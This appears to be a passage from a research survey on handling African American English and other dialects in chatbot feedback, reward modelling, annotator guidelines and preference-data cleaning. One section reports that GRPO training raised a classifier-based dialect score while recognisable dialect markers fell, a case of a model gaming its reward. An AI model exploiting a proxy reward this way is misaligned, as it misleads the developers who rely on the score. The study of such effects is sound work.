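Varied training data worked better than rewriting, though only the 2.9% gain is marked as statistically significant. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the varied data included three versions of every message, and its size may explain part of its advantage. The rewriting was also a weak form of normalization, since it gave each message a randomly chosen style from the training data and didn't try to make it clearer.

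The experiment varied register, not dialect, which may be why its result differs from the Vietnamese one. Vietnamese dialects use words that the translation systems didn't recognize, so replacing those words helped. "Flights hotels?" contains nothing unfamiliar, so a rewrite could only preserve or damage its meaning. This suggests rewriting a complaint if its vocabulary or grammar is unfamiliar to the reader, but not if it is merely blunt.

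Some methods train small add-on modules to make a model more robust to dialect input. *DiaLLM* (2026) lists several and cites work that narrowed the gap for Québec French through further pretraining, with little loss on other tests. But it notes that nobody had systematically compared such methods for dialect adaptation.

### Learning from raw follow-ups

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models on users' follow-up messages without rewriting or labeling them. The model looks back at each word of the chatbot's answer and calculates how much the user's next message changes that word's probability:

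score of a word = log [ P(word, given the conversation and the follow-up) / P(word, given the conversation alone) ]

Training makes words with positive scores more likely and words with negative scores less likely. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet", and replies "I said YES or NO only." If seeing the reply lowers the model's probability for "water" from 0.60 to 0.15, the word scores log(0.15/0.60) ≈ −1.4, and training makes the model less likely to add the unwanted explanation.

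The main experiment used 14,000 WildChat conversations, about 50,000 interactions in all, from a subset that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. A second run used 14,000 conversations drawn at random from WildChat. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B:

| Test | Before training | Selected chats | Random chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general quality) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
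| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard, mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Random chats gave smaller gains than chats selected for feedback, and a slight loss in mathematics and coding. Selecting for feedback is worthwhile, but a team worried that this step excludes dialect speakers could relax it without severely harming the model.

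Kleine Buening and colleagues did not measure dialect, and their method doesn't avoid the comprehension problem. When a follow-up was unrelated to the answer, the scores were close to zero and the model learned almost nothing. The same could happen with "It be mixing up my dates" if the model doesn't understand the sentence. The complaint would then have no effect, even though it passed through the pipeline unaltered and was counted as kept in the retention rate.

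Raw chats are also less varied than one might expect, since AAE features are rare in WildChat. A team that wants varied training text would have to collect some of it from dialect speakers.

### Adding a gloss

A third possibility is to keep the original and explain only the passages that a reader might get wrong. For example:

> It be giving me the wrong dose. [*be*: probably means this happens repeatedly]
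>
> It been wrong. [either "it has been wrong" or "it has been wrong for a long time"]

Unlike a rewrite, a gloss can state two readings without choosing between them. But a person or model first has to find the passages that need a gloss. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, asked models to find five AAE features, including habitual *be*, in 100 excerpts from recorded interviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning found 98% of the occurrences, and 85% of its flags were correct. Without reasoning it found 91%, but only 57% of its flags were correct. GPT-4.1 mini found 75%, and 61% of its flags were correct.

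False flags do less harm here than in a rewriting tool, because an unnecessary note leaves the user's words unchanged. A wrong explanation could still mislead a labeler, and the study tested whether models can spot a feature but not whether they can explain what it means. It also left out remote-past *been*, probably the feature that most needs an explanation.

A model doesn't need to name the writer's dialect to gloss or translate a text. When Klisura and colleagues removed all information about the dialect from the prompt, even its name, the final score fell only from 0.597 to 0.589. *DialectLLM* (2026) found that even Claude Opus 4.1 struggled to tell varieties of English apart, but its conclusion that such a model can't reliably understand what the user wants seems too strong.

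### Four policies compared

| Policy | Comprehension | Meaning lost | Privacy | Cost | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | Depends on how well the reader knows the dialect | None in the text, but readers may misread it | Dialect stays visible | Lowest | Nothing to reverse |
| Rewritten only | Usually easier, but hides the rewriter's mistakes | Highest risk | Hides some clues to identity | Rewriting and checking every message | None |
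| Both linked | Reader can use either version | Low, if people consult the original | Same exposure as the original | Highest: also needs controls on who sees which version | Full |
| Original with gloss | Good where the gloss is right | Low, but a wrong gloss misleads | Same as the original, and the gloss can mark the writer as a dialect speaker | Checking uncertain passages only | Full |

Keeping only the rewrite is irreversible because different originals can lead to the same standard sentence. "It be giving me the wrong dose" and "It giving me the wrong dose" can both become "It is giving me the wrong dose", and nobody can then tell which one the user typed. If the rewrite loses tense, repetition or urgency, that information can't be recovered.

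The main expense is paying people for their time. Ta and colleagues paid about four US cents for each pair of Vietnamese sentences, which would come to $3,800 for 100,000 complaints. Paying AAE speakers in the United States would cost many times that. A gloss is cheaper if most complaints contain nothing uncertain.

### Dialect and privacy

The only real advantage of keeping just the rewrite is privacy. Dialect can reveal where people come from and suggest their ethnicity. Sometimes a single word is enough to narrow down the place, such as "bui" for "vui" ("happy"), which Ta and colleagues describe as local to Quang Tri province. In a small group of users, a colleague or neighbour could identify the writer from that word and the topic of their complaint.

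Rewriting removes only some of this information. A standard English version of the appointment complaint still mentions a Friday appointment, and Dimakis and colleagues' classifier could still sometimes predict a Greek proverb's region after normalization. All four policies need a separate step to remove names, dates and places.

Leaving out a dialect label doesn't hide the dialect. Yang trained a simple classifier on the internal states of nine models as they answered matched questions, and it distinguished AAE from standard English with at least 99% accuracy. Real messages would be harder to sort than matched pairs, but anyone with access to the original text could try something similar.

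A team that keeps originals should therefore restrict who can open them and set a date for deleting them. If a user asks the company to delete a complaint, the team can also use the link between versions to find and delete every copy.

### Matching the policy to the purpose

**Searching complaints** works best when the original and rewritten versions are linked. A keyword search of the originals for "keeps giving the wrong dose" will miss "be givin me da wrong dose". A search by meaning is more likely to find it, since the embedding model that Yang tested gave AAE tweets and their standard versions much higher similarity scores than unrelated texts. Engineers should read the original complaint before deciding what went wrong.

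**Training a reward model** calls for the original text, because the model should learn from prompts like those users will send. The labeler also needs a gloss that explains what the user meant. A team can add rewritten prompts for variety, as Zhang and Yu did with style, provided someone has checked that the same answer is still the better one.

Labelers shouldn't normally see the original and the full rewrite together. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that models show more bias when language varieties are presented side by side, so a team that uses a model as a labeler should assume its labels could be affected too.

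**Measuring satisfaction** requires both the original and the rewritten text, because rewriting can change the result. Ta and colleagues ran a sentiment classifier on 1,603 Vietnamese comments, using labels from two language models as the reference. Normalization raised the classifier's accuracy from 51% to 62%, and the share of negative comments it correctly identified from 45% to 62%. The classifier did slightly worse on positive comments, where normalization corrected 12 errors but introduced 28. The published precision and recall figures imply that it labeled about 30% fewer comments as positive after normalization.

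When a company starts normalizing its feedback, measured satisfaction among dialect speakers could drop even if the product has not changed. The company should score both the original and the normalized text for a while and avoid comparing figures from before and after the switch.

The case for keeping only the rewritten text is strongest for copies of the data shared outside the company. Outside researchers could study which faults people report without seeing how each person writes. They couldn't use those copies to study how the chatbot treats dialect, so the company would have to do that work itself or give them controlled access to the originals.

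## Deciding how a model should answer dialect speakers

Whichever version of a complaint a team keeps, labelers will go on to compare answers to it. Suppose they see these two answers to the complaint about the appointments:

> My bad. Your appointment is on Friday, and I fixed it.
>
> My bad. Your appointment on Friday, and I fixed it.

The second answer leaves out the copula "is", as AAE allows, and is otherwise identical. Labelers need to know whether that makes it better, worse or neither. If their guidelines don't say, many will probably take the missing "is" for a mistake. In *"One-Size-Fits-All"?* (2023), Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues asked US crowdworkers to judge suggested replies to short messages, some of them written with AAE grammar. When the crowdworkers wrote better replies to the AAE messages, they hardly ever used AAE. Some thought that suggestions should be "grammatically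 correct" for everyone.

A reward model would learn labelers' habit of choosing standard English answers. If 80% of labelers chose a standard answer over an African American English (AAE) answer with the same information, the Bradley–Terry formula would put the standard answer's score ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.4 points higher. The reward model could then score a standard answer with the wrong day above an AAE answer with the right one, if getting the day right added less than 1.4 points. A team therefore has to decide how the model should answer dialect speakers before labeling starts.

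### Three separate aims

A developer might want a model to understand AAE, to reply respectfully in standard English, or to reply in AAE. A model can do any one of these without the others. It might write fluent AAE but apologise for a single mistake when the user had used habitual *be* to describe a recurring one. It might also understand the complaint but begin its answer by correcting the user's grammar.

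People in the studies below disagree about whether a model should reply in the user's dialect, though none object to being understood. A single label for the "better" answer can hide this disagreement, because a labeler who picks an answer in African American English (AAE) may like the dialect or may have noticed that only that answer addressed the user's actual problem.

### Being corrected

*Should AI Mimic People?* provides the best evidence on correction. Its 13 Black American participants spent three minutes typing gossip in Google Docs, as if texting a best friend, and then discussed the software's suggestions. Several found the red underlining hurtful, especially under their own names. One said it made her self-conscious about using a word she knew was right. Another objected that "just because it doesn't understand it doesn't mean it's wrong".

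But many of them also valued these tools for work emails and job applications, where they wanted to sound professional. They seem to have minded unrequested corrections more than correction itself. The sample is small and well educated (ten of the 13 had at least a bachelor's degree), and the researchers recruited it partly through the lead researcher's social networks. The study also concerns writing tools, but a chatbot that rephrases a complaint in standard English before answering it does much the same thing as the red line.

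### Being imitated

In the second half of the session, ChatGPT continued each participant's story in an imitation of the same vernacular. One participant gave it an "A for effort". Another called it "almost disrespectful" and compared the result to Black characters in films from the 1970s. Two others said they would welcome AI tools that could converse in AAE.

Fleisig and colleagues found a similar split in 2024 with two now outdated models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For each of ten varieties of English, at least 11 native speakers rated replies to informal messages on five-point scales. GPT-3.5 answered nearly everyone in standard English, keeping 3% of the AAE features in the messages but 78% of the standard American ones. Speakers of the eight non-standard varieties rated its replies 15% more condescending and 25% more demeaning than speakers of standard American and British English did, so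 replying in standard English does not ensure that a reply is respectful. Some of the gap may come from differences in the messages, though. For example, the AAE messages were tweets and the standard ones were Reddit posts.

Telling GPT-3.5 to imitate the writer made its answers worse. For the non-standard varieties, ratings of its comprehension fell by 6% and ratings of stereotyping rose by 10%. The study tested GPT-4 only with imitation. For the same varieties, its comprehension ratings were higher than those of GPT-3.5 with imitation, but its stereotyping ratings were also 14% higher. For the two standard varieties, its stereotyping ratings were 39% higher, so GPT-4 seems to have overdone its imitations of everyone.

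Two experiments from 2025 asked AAE speakers to compare chatbots directly. In one, *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 rewrite the chatbot's side of 100 conversations in light, medium or heavy AAE. Twelve university students who often used AAE rated the results. The standard English version scored best on every quality, by especially wide margins for trustworthiness and fit with the chatbot's role. Heavy AAE did worst. It had more than three respelled words per turn, far more than the lighter versions, and the researchers suspect that these made it read as exaggerated.

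In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025), 498 AAE speakers watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details in them. One agent suggested answers in AAE for one video, and another suggested answers in standard English for the other. Participants accepted the standard English agent's answers slightly more often (effect size 0.12, where 0.2 counts as small). They also trusted it more (0.19), found it less frustrating (0.21) and preferred it when asked to choose (0.44). One participant said the AAE agent sounded like a joke, while another said its answers felt "more like me talking". A parallel group of 487 speakers of Queer slang had no overall preference, so the AAE result may not apply to other communities.

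These experiments are good evidence against having a chatbot use AAE unprompted, but neither tested a chatbot that replies in AAE to users who use it themselves. Finch and colleagues converted only the chatbot's turns, so it used AAE with a user who wrote standard English. Participants in the video experiment clicked buttons instead of typing to the agent. The agent's AAE was also limited to ten stock phrases, which GPT-4 translated and other participants checked.

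The students' reactions to speech also suggest they weren't rejecting everything associated with Black speakers. In a second test with eight raters, Finch and colleagues gave the chatbot a synthetic African American voice. When the wording was standard, this voice scored higher than a standard American voice for warmth, ease of communication and similarity to the listener.

### Wanting the choice

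Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans which language an AI tool should use in various situations. Respondents could choose standard English every time, AAE every time, automatic matching, a switch that the user controls, or no preference. Most answers favoured either standard English or the switch. Standard English was the clear favourite for completing emails, while automatic matching was more acceptable for text messages.

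In a separate task, 228 Black American annotators judged passages continued by either people or models. The models had first seen a few real examples of AAE. On a scale from −2 to 2 for containing AAE features, annotators gave GPT-4o-mini's continuations of AAE interviews 1.18 and the speakers' actual words 0.18. Sandoval and colleagues treat this as a sign that models can write credible AAE, but it may equally show that models overuse AAE features. Annotators didn't find most of the machine-written text mocking, but Llama 3's continuations of tweets scored 0.14 for mockery, compared with −0.79 for the originals.

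Crowdworkers in the reply-suggestion study were also divided, with about as many saying suggestions should "always" adapt to dialect as saying they "never" should. AAE speakers were more open to adapting, but there were only 14 of them. Unlike a chatbot's answer, a suggested reply is sent by a person, who may not speak AAE. One crowdworker who didn't speak it changed "Ok, sounds good" to "No big, I gotta car" to match the person they were replying to.

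All the models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may write better AAE.

### Rewarding a count of dialect features

A team that wants replies in a dialect needs a way to judge their quality, and the obvious measure is how many dialect features they contain. *DiaLLM* tested this measure on three small open models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using Australian, Indian and Northern British English.

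The researchers first trained each model further on about 20 million tokens from 18 varieties of English. Then they used rules to convert the preferred answers in a public preference dataset into one of the three dialects. Each new preference pair had the dialect version as the preferred answer and the standard original as the rejected one. This produced between 11,800 and 18,400 pairs per dialect. Training on these pairs teaches a model that dialect is better for every user, because the researchers converted the answers but not the prompts.

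After fine-tuning on the dialect answers, the researchers compared three further methods. DPO learned from the pairs. The other two, GRPO and GSPO, had the model write four answers to each prompt and moved it towards the ones with the highest reward:

R = 0.8 × D + 0.1 × M₁ + 0.1 × M₂, where D = log(1 + Σ pᵢ)

M₁ and M₂ measure how closely an answer keeps the meaning of the dialect answer in the dataset. D is the dialect score, and pᵢ is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer contains feature i. The list has 20 features for Australian English, 30 for Northern British and 38 for Indian English. (The researchers put all three components on a common scale before adding them.)

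If the classifier gives two features a probability of 100% and the rest 0%, D is log 3 ≈ 1.10. If it gives each of the 38 Indian English features a probability of 5%, D is almost as high, at log 2.9 ≈ 1.06, even though the answer may contain no recognisable dialect. D also ignores whether a feature suits the sentence. One Northern British answer contained the phrase "align with me core values", which puts the dialect *me* into corporate language.

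GRPO raised D the most in all three models. The researchers then counted dialect markers with hand-written rules that played no part in the reward. The table shows D and the number of these markers per 1,000 tokens.

| Training | Llama: D | Llama: markers | Qwen: D | Qwen: markers | Gemma: D | Gemma: markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 1.54 | 1.51 | 1.55 | 2.34 | 1.57 | 2.36 |
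| DPO | 1.47 | 1.77 | 1.50 | 2.32 | 1.50 | 1.79 |
| GRPO | 1.60 | 1.24 | 1.59 | 0.87 | 1.63 | 1.69 |
| GSPO | 1.55 | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.40 | 1.62 | 1.44 |

In Llama and Qwen, the method with the highest dialect score produced the fewest markers. Two native or near-native speakers of each variety also picked the most dialectal of three Llama answers. They chose DPO's answer about half the time for Indian and Northern British English, and GSPO's most often for Australian English. They chose GRPO's least often in all three varieties.

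The human result is weak evidence on its own. The two judges of Indian English picked the same answer in only 12% of cases, while random choices would match in about a third. The marker counts are consistent with the human result but sparse, since only 3.3% of the Australian answers contained any marker. The judges also picked the answer that sounded most dialectal, which isn't necessarily the one they would like to receive.

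*DialectLLM*, a separate project from the similarly named *DiaLLM*, examines what a model should write. Its researchers asked native linguists and other speakers of several national varieties to review the grammatical features in eWAVE, the atlas from which *DiaLLM* took its list. The annotators marked how common each feature is among speakers and whether a model should use it. Depending on the variety, they decided that models should not use up to 90% of the features. All of them agreed, for instance, that people often say "I am, like, really tired" but that a model shouldn't. A reward that counts features from this atlas therefore probably encourages many that speakers don't want a chatbot to use.

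A labeler with a checklist of dialect features would make the same mistake as the formula. Kou and colleagues offer a better approach to labeling, with preference pairs that penalize a reply for using much less dialect than the user, much more, or any at all when the user wrote standard English. Training a small open model on these pairs made its replies match users' dialect more, with no detectable rise in dialect for users of standard English. Training on pairs that simply preferred dialect made the model use it with those users too, and some Singlish replies contained over nine times as many of the trained features as the user's message.

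### Respect or mimicry

People often speak more like each other to show goodwill, and a chatbot that never does so with AAE speakers treats their English as something to understand but not use. *DiaLLM* argues that speakers should at least have the option of a reply in their own variety. One participant in the interviews thought this would make the tools more inclusive.

But when friends converge in how they speak, each knows who the other is. A chatbot doesn't belong to the community, and its guess about the user may be wrong. One AAE speaker in the video experiment disliked the idea of an AI using AAE, especially if the programmer wasn't Black. More accurate AAE grammar wouldn't resolve that objection, though it might satisfy people who complain that the imitation is clumsy.

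There is also disagreement about how much weight to give the preference for standard English. Some participants called the standard agent's English "proper", which could reflect the stigma that AAE speakers grow up with. Finch and colleagues suggest that tastes may change as people get used to other kinds of chatbot. Both may be true, but developers would have little basis for telling AAE speakers that they don't know what they want. On this evidence, the most defensible policy is to answer AAE speakers in standard English by default and let users change the setting. Speakers of other varieties may want something else. Nigerian Pidgin speakers, whom deployed chatbots already answer partly in Pidgin, need to be surveyed separately.

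### A sample guideline for annotators

This version assumes a general-purpose assistant with that default. AAE speakers should review it before anyone uses it.

1. *Work out what the user means first. If you aren't sure, pass the pair to someone who speaks the variety.* A labeler who reads "it be" as "it is" will reward an answer to the wrong complaint.

2. *Prefer the answer that deals with what the user meant, whatever variety it is in.* Speakers who disagree about imitation still want the model to understand them.

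3. *If two answers differ only in variety and the user hasn't asked for one, mark a tie.* This stops labelers from adding a bonus for standard English. It won't make models use more dialect, because their answers are nearly all standard already and reward models tend to keep them that way.

4. *If the user has asked for a variety, in the chat or in the settings, prefer the answer that uses it naturally.* Sandoval and colleagues found support for letting users choose. The rule applies equally to someone who writes in AAE and asks for standard English.

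5. *Mark down an answer that corrects or remarks on the user's English, unless the user wanted help with it.* Unrequested corrections hurt several of the interviewees, but some of them valued help with professional writing.

6. *Mark down an answer that talks down to the user.* Fleisig and colleagues' raters found condescension in replies written in standard English, so a labeler can't assume that a standard answer is polite.

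7. *Match the user's level of formality, but don't treat slang as a substitute for dialect.* Lucy and colleagues' crowdworkers rejected informal replies to casual messages 9.5% of the time, against 28.6% for less casual ones. A short, plain answer suits a short, plain complaint in any variety.

8. *Never count dialect features. Mark down an answer that uses noticeably more of them than the user did, or that respells ordinary words to look like an accent.* GRPO's results show how a count can go up while recognisable dialect goes down, and the heavily respelled chatbots scored worst with AAE speakers.

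9. *Don't guess the user's race or background, and don't add dialect for someone who wrote standard English.* Some AAE speakers switch to standard English before they type, and an answer in AAE would override that choice.

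## Checking annotators and discarding labels

A team may still discard the work of a labeler who follows these guidelines. Suppose she speaks AAE and is comparing two chatbot answers to the complaint "It be mixing up my dates." One answer goes through every date the chatbot has saved. The other apologises and corrects the Friday appointment. She knows that *be* describes a recurring fault, so she picks the first. A supervisor who takes *be* for a slip thinks the user is reporting a single error and picks the second answer, which is shorter and fixes that error. If the team trusts the supervisor, it will count her label as a mistake, and after enough such disagreements it may discard all her labels.

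### How teams find suspect labels

A team can check a labeler against other people by mixing in test questions with known answers, having an expert relabel a sample, or measuring how often labelers agree. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe expert checks as the industry's usual method. They also warn that preferences differ from labels on photographs because two careful people can prefer different answers, so a disagreement doesn't prove that either is wrong.

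Other checks compare the label with a model's opinion. A language model can act as a judge by scoring both answers, and the team then suspects any pair in which the rejected answer scores higher. A reward model can do the same through the reward gap:

RwGap(d) = r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)

Here d is a preference pair with prompt x, chosen answer y_c, and rejected answer y_r, and r is the reward model's score. A negative gap means that the rejected answer scored higher than the chosen one. A team can also have several reward models vote on each label.

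Teams that use the reward gap often treat a fixed share of the data as mislabeled, such as the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps. This can remove labels that the model agrees with. If a reward model interprets AAE prompts poorly, it may score the two answers almost equally even when it ranks them correctly. The filter could then discard an AAE pair with a gap of 0.2 but keep its standard English counterpart with a gap of 1.5.

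### When a careful labeler looks careless

Liu and colleagues model a labeler as someone who reads a pair carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. Her rate of agreement with an expert is then:

agreement = 1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2)

In this formula, p is the chance that a careful labeler picks the first answer and q is the chance that the expert does. Careful work raises agreement above 50% if the two lean the same way and lowers it below 50% if they lean in opposite directions.

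Suppose careful AAE speakers would pick the first answer to the complaint 90% of the time, while experts who misread *be* would pick it 30% of the time. A careful AAE speaker would then agree with the expert on 34% of such pairs, less than the 50% expected from flipping a coin. The guideline to send unclear pairs to speakers of the variety makes this worse, because it gives AAE speakers more of the pairs on which the expert is likely to mark them wrong.

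Agreement with other labelers has the same flaw if most of them don't know AAE, and so do test questions if the person who wrote the answer key doesn't know it. Tying labelers' pay to the results of such checks, as in the contracts Liu and colleagues analyse, can add to the problem. Under a contract based on agreement with an expert, an AAE speaker would earn more by guessing what the expert thinks the user meant.

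Liu and colleagues propose giving labelers some pairs twice and checking whether they choose the same answer both times. The expected agreement is 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2, where η is 1 for a careful labeler and 0 for one who flips a coin, and δ is a small allowance for honest changes of mind. With δ at 0.1, the careful labeler repeats her answer 95% of the time and the coin-flipper 50%. These rates don't depend on whether anyone else shares the labeler's preferences. The method also takes less work than expert review. On three of the four datasets they examined, an expert would have to check between 100 and 500 labels per person to separate careful from careless work reliably.

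But a labeler who always takes *be* for *is* would also score 95%. Repeated pairs can reveal carelessness, but not a misreading that the labeler makes every time. To catch that, a team needs test questions in AAE with answers set by AAE speakers.

### Who a consistency filter removes

Filtering out inconsistent people can also change the judgments in the remaining labels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words, and 16.7% of the time a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

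The researchers then gave each person an inconsistency ratio, which is the variance of the person's ratings within one type of harm, such as privacy, divided by the variance expected if that person's ratings were grouped at random. A ratio near 1 means the type of harm hardly affects how the person rates a prompt.

According to the paper, filtering out people with high ratios flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. People with ratios above the median had rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than those below it, so the filter made the labels stricter as well as more consistent. An appendix reports that in simulated panels of five, 17 verdicts flipped when the panels contained only consistent people and 11 when they contained only inconsistent ones. The 18.6% is hard to check because the appendix doesn't explain how these counts relate to it.

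The ratio can also reflect things other than carelessness. Someone who gives a mild privacy question 10 and a serious one 90 has high variance within privacy, and may look inconsistent for drawing a sensible distinction. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering on the ratio would produce a better reward model.

The study checked whether the filter would affect some groups more than others. Age, sex, education, politics and race predicted very little. The ratio for Black annotators was 0.03 higher than for others with similar characteristics (standard error 0.04), which is compatible with no difference. The analysis included only 97 people, so it could have missed a modest difference. The study also has no information on which varieties of English people speak, and doesn't test how consistently they rate text in AAE. People who don't know the dialect might well rate it less consistently,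 because they would be guessing.

### How people judge African American English

Labelers can also be perfectly consistent in judging AAE harshly. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested whether information about dialect changes people's judgments. They asked crowdworkers whether each of 1,351 tweets from two datasets of toxic language was offensive to them, and whether it could offend anyone. Five workers judged each tweet in each of three conditions, and nobody took part in more than one condition.

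The control group saw only the tweet. The second group also saw which dialect a classifier had assigned to it, with instructions to think of dialect as a stand-in for the author's race. The third group received encouragement to consider the author's likely race, again based on the dialect. These are the shares of AAE tweets that workers called offensive:

| Condition | Could offend anyone | Offensive to the worker |
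|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Dialect shown | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race mentioned | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information clearly reduced the share of AAE tweets that workers thought could offend somebody. The share that workers themselves found offensive fell by a statistically significant amount only in the race condition.

The tweets were the same in all three conditions, so at least some of the original "offensive" labels depended on what the workers knew about the dialect. But the experiment can't establish which labels were right. The sample was chosen to include tweets that earlier annotators had called toxic, and some of them may be offensive in any dialect. About three quarters of the workers identified as White, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment also had no panel of AAE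 speakers whose labels could be compared with the workers' labels.

For preference labels, telling labelers about a user's dialect is more attractive than telling them about the user's race, since the sample guideline asks them not to guess race. But both sets of instructions in the experiment involved race. A neutral gloss on *be* might work as well or better, because it also explains what the word means, but the experiment didn't include one.

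A team's choice of annotators also affects its labels. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports two online studies with participants from a range of backgrounds and political views. More conservative participants, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were more likely to rate AAE posts as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic. These are associations, and rating toxicity is not the same task as choosing between two chatbot answers. Still, if most of a team's labelers share one of these attitudes, a check based on agreement with the majority would score them as more accurate than the labelers who don't share it.

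### Cleaning preference data with models

Asking a model to check the labels is much cheaper than asking people. *Clean First, Align Later*, by Yeh and Li, puts the cost of having GPT-4o check the roughly 160,000 pairs in the Anthropic-HH dataset at about $350. The paper introduces PrefCleanBench, a benchmark of 13 cleaning methods, and gives a formal definition of the task. It describes a preference dataset as a mixture:

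P = (1 − α)P₊ + αP₋

Preference data cleaning means removing or correcting answer pairs that have a wrong label, a poor prompt or two poor answers, until only pairs with a good prompt and a reliable label remain. This definition treats every pair as either good or bad, so it has no category for a pair on which speakers of African American English (AAE) reliably choose one answer and everyone else reliably chooses the other.

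Two of the 13 methods use GPT-4o as a judge, six use reward models, and five use rules about the data, such as keeping the most complex prompts. Several come in two versions, one that removes suspect pairs and one that reverses their labels. Yeh and Li trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on cleaned versions of four datasets. One of these, UltraFeedback, has labels from GPT-4 instead of people. A separate reward model then scored the trained models' answers. The table shows the average scores for some of the methods.

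| Method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o as judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Of 13 methods, removing a pair when more than half of six reward models disagreed with its label gave the highest average on all four datasets. Reversing the same labels did worse on every dataset and halved the score on PKU-SafeRLHF. Yeh and Li argue that this is because many of the flagged pairs had no good label to restore. They read 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 and found many greetings, vague questions and requests that left out necessary information. Some of the flagged labels were also correct.

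Teams that clean complaints without reading the earlier turns can mistake a clear complaint for a vague prompt. "This answer wrong," for example, is very clear in its conversation.

GPT-4o's judging criteria, which include depth, creativity and level of detail, could also work against some dialect speakers. A labeler who thought that a short, plain answer suited a short, plain complaint would often disagree with GPT-4o, and those labels would be discarded.

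The benchmark's main weakness is that models both cleaned the data and scored the results. A reward model produced the average score. In the other main comparison, GPT-4o judged answers from models trained on cleaned data against answers from models trained on uncleaned data. If the cleaning and scoring models misread African American English (AAE) in the same way, discarding AAE speakers' labels could raise the final score.

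Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with two other reward models. The majority vote again came first on all four datasets with OffsetBias, but on only two with the other model, which scored no cleaning highest on UltraFeedback. Mire and colleagues also tested OffsetBias and found that its accuracy was five points lower in AAE. The only human check covered 50 prompts from one dataset. Yeh and Li report that people largely agreed with GPT-4o, but they don't give the figure.

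None of the results is broken down by dialect or by group of annotators. The benchmark also does not measure how many good labels each method removes, because nobody knows which labels in these datasets are right. Yeh and Li name this as a limitation.

### Six reward models and one label

One of Mire and colleagues' reward models matched the labels on 80% of pairs in standard English and 73% in AAE. If all the labels are right, flagging every mismatch would wrongly flag 20% of the standard pairs and 27% of the AAE pairs.

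Now let six such models vote, and remove a pair when at least four of them disagree with its label. If each model has an error rate of e and their errors are independent, the chance of removing a correct label is:

P = 15e⁴(1 − e)² + 6e⁵(1 − e) + e⁶

The three terms are the chances that exactly four, five or six models are wrong. Their sum is 1.7% for standard English and 4.9% for AAE. Voting saves most of the correct labels in both varieties, but it widens the relative gap. A single model is about a third more likely to flag a correct label in AAE than in standard English, and the committee is almost three times as likely to remove one.

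Real reward models don't make independent errors. Three of the six in PrefCleanBench build on the same model, Gemma-2-27B, and the other three on versions of Llama 3. Models trained on the same English text are likely to make errors on the same sentences, and Mire and colleagues found little AAE in the preference data that reward models learn from. In Yang's study, every reward model scored AAE higher on some kinds of problem and lower on others. The direction still varied by topic after averaging across the models, which suggests that they share some of these tendencies.

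The next table shows the effect of changing only the overlap between models. Each model's own error rate stays at 20% for standard English and 27% for AAE.

| Overlap between the six models' errors | Correct standard labels removed | Correct AAE labels removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 4.9% |
| Half of each model's errors occur in all six | 10.2% | 14.1% |
| Only the extra seven points in AAE occur in all six | 1.7% | 9.0% |
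| Complete | 20% | 27% |

The third row is the most worrying for dialect speakers. If the models' ordinary mistakes are scattered but they all get the same AAE constructions wrong, the vote corrects only the scattered mistakes. Correct AAE labels are then five times as likely to be discarded.

These inputs are rough. The model in the example has one of the two largest accuracy drops among the 17 that Mire and colleagues tested. With their average drop of four points, the independent vote would remove 3.3% of correct AAE labels instead of 4.9%. Mire and colleagues also used software to convert the prompts and answers into AAE, and assumed that the original labels still applied. The drop could be smaller in real preference data, where few answers contain AAE, or larger with AAE that people wrote themselves. The six models in PrefCleanBench are also more accurate than the one in the example.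 They scored between 90% and 95% on RewardBench in standard English, though many pairs in ordinary preference data are harder to judge. Yeh and Li didn't test them on AAE.

### How many labels are wrong

Bad labels are common, which helps justify cleaning. In another dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, one person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with a polite greeting. Another gave scores of 47 and 1 to the same answer, which merely repeated the prompt. Liu and colleagues cite several papers reporting more than 20% noise in preference datasets.

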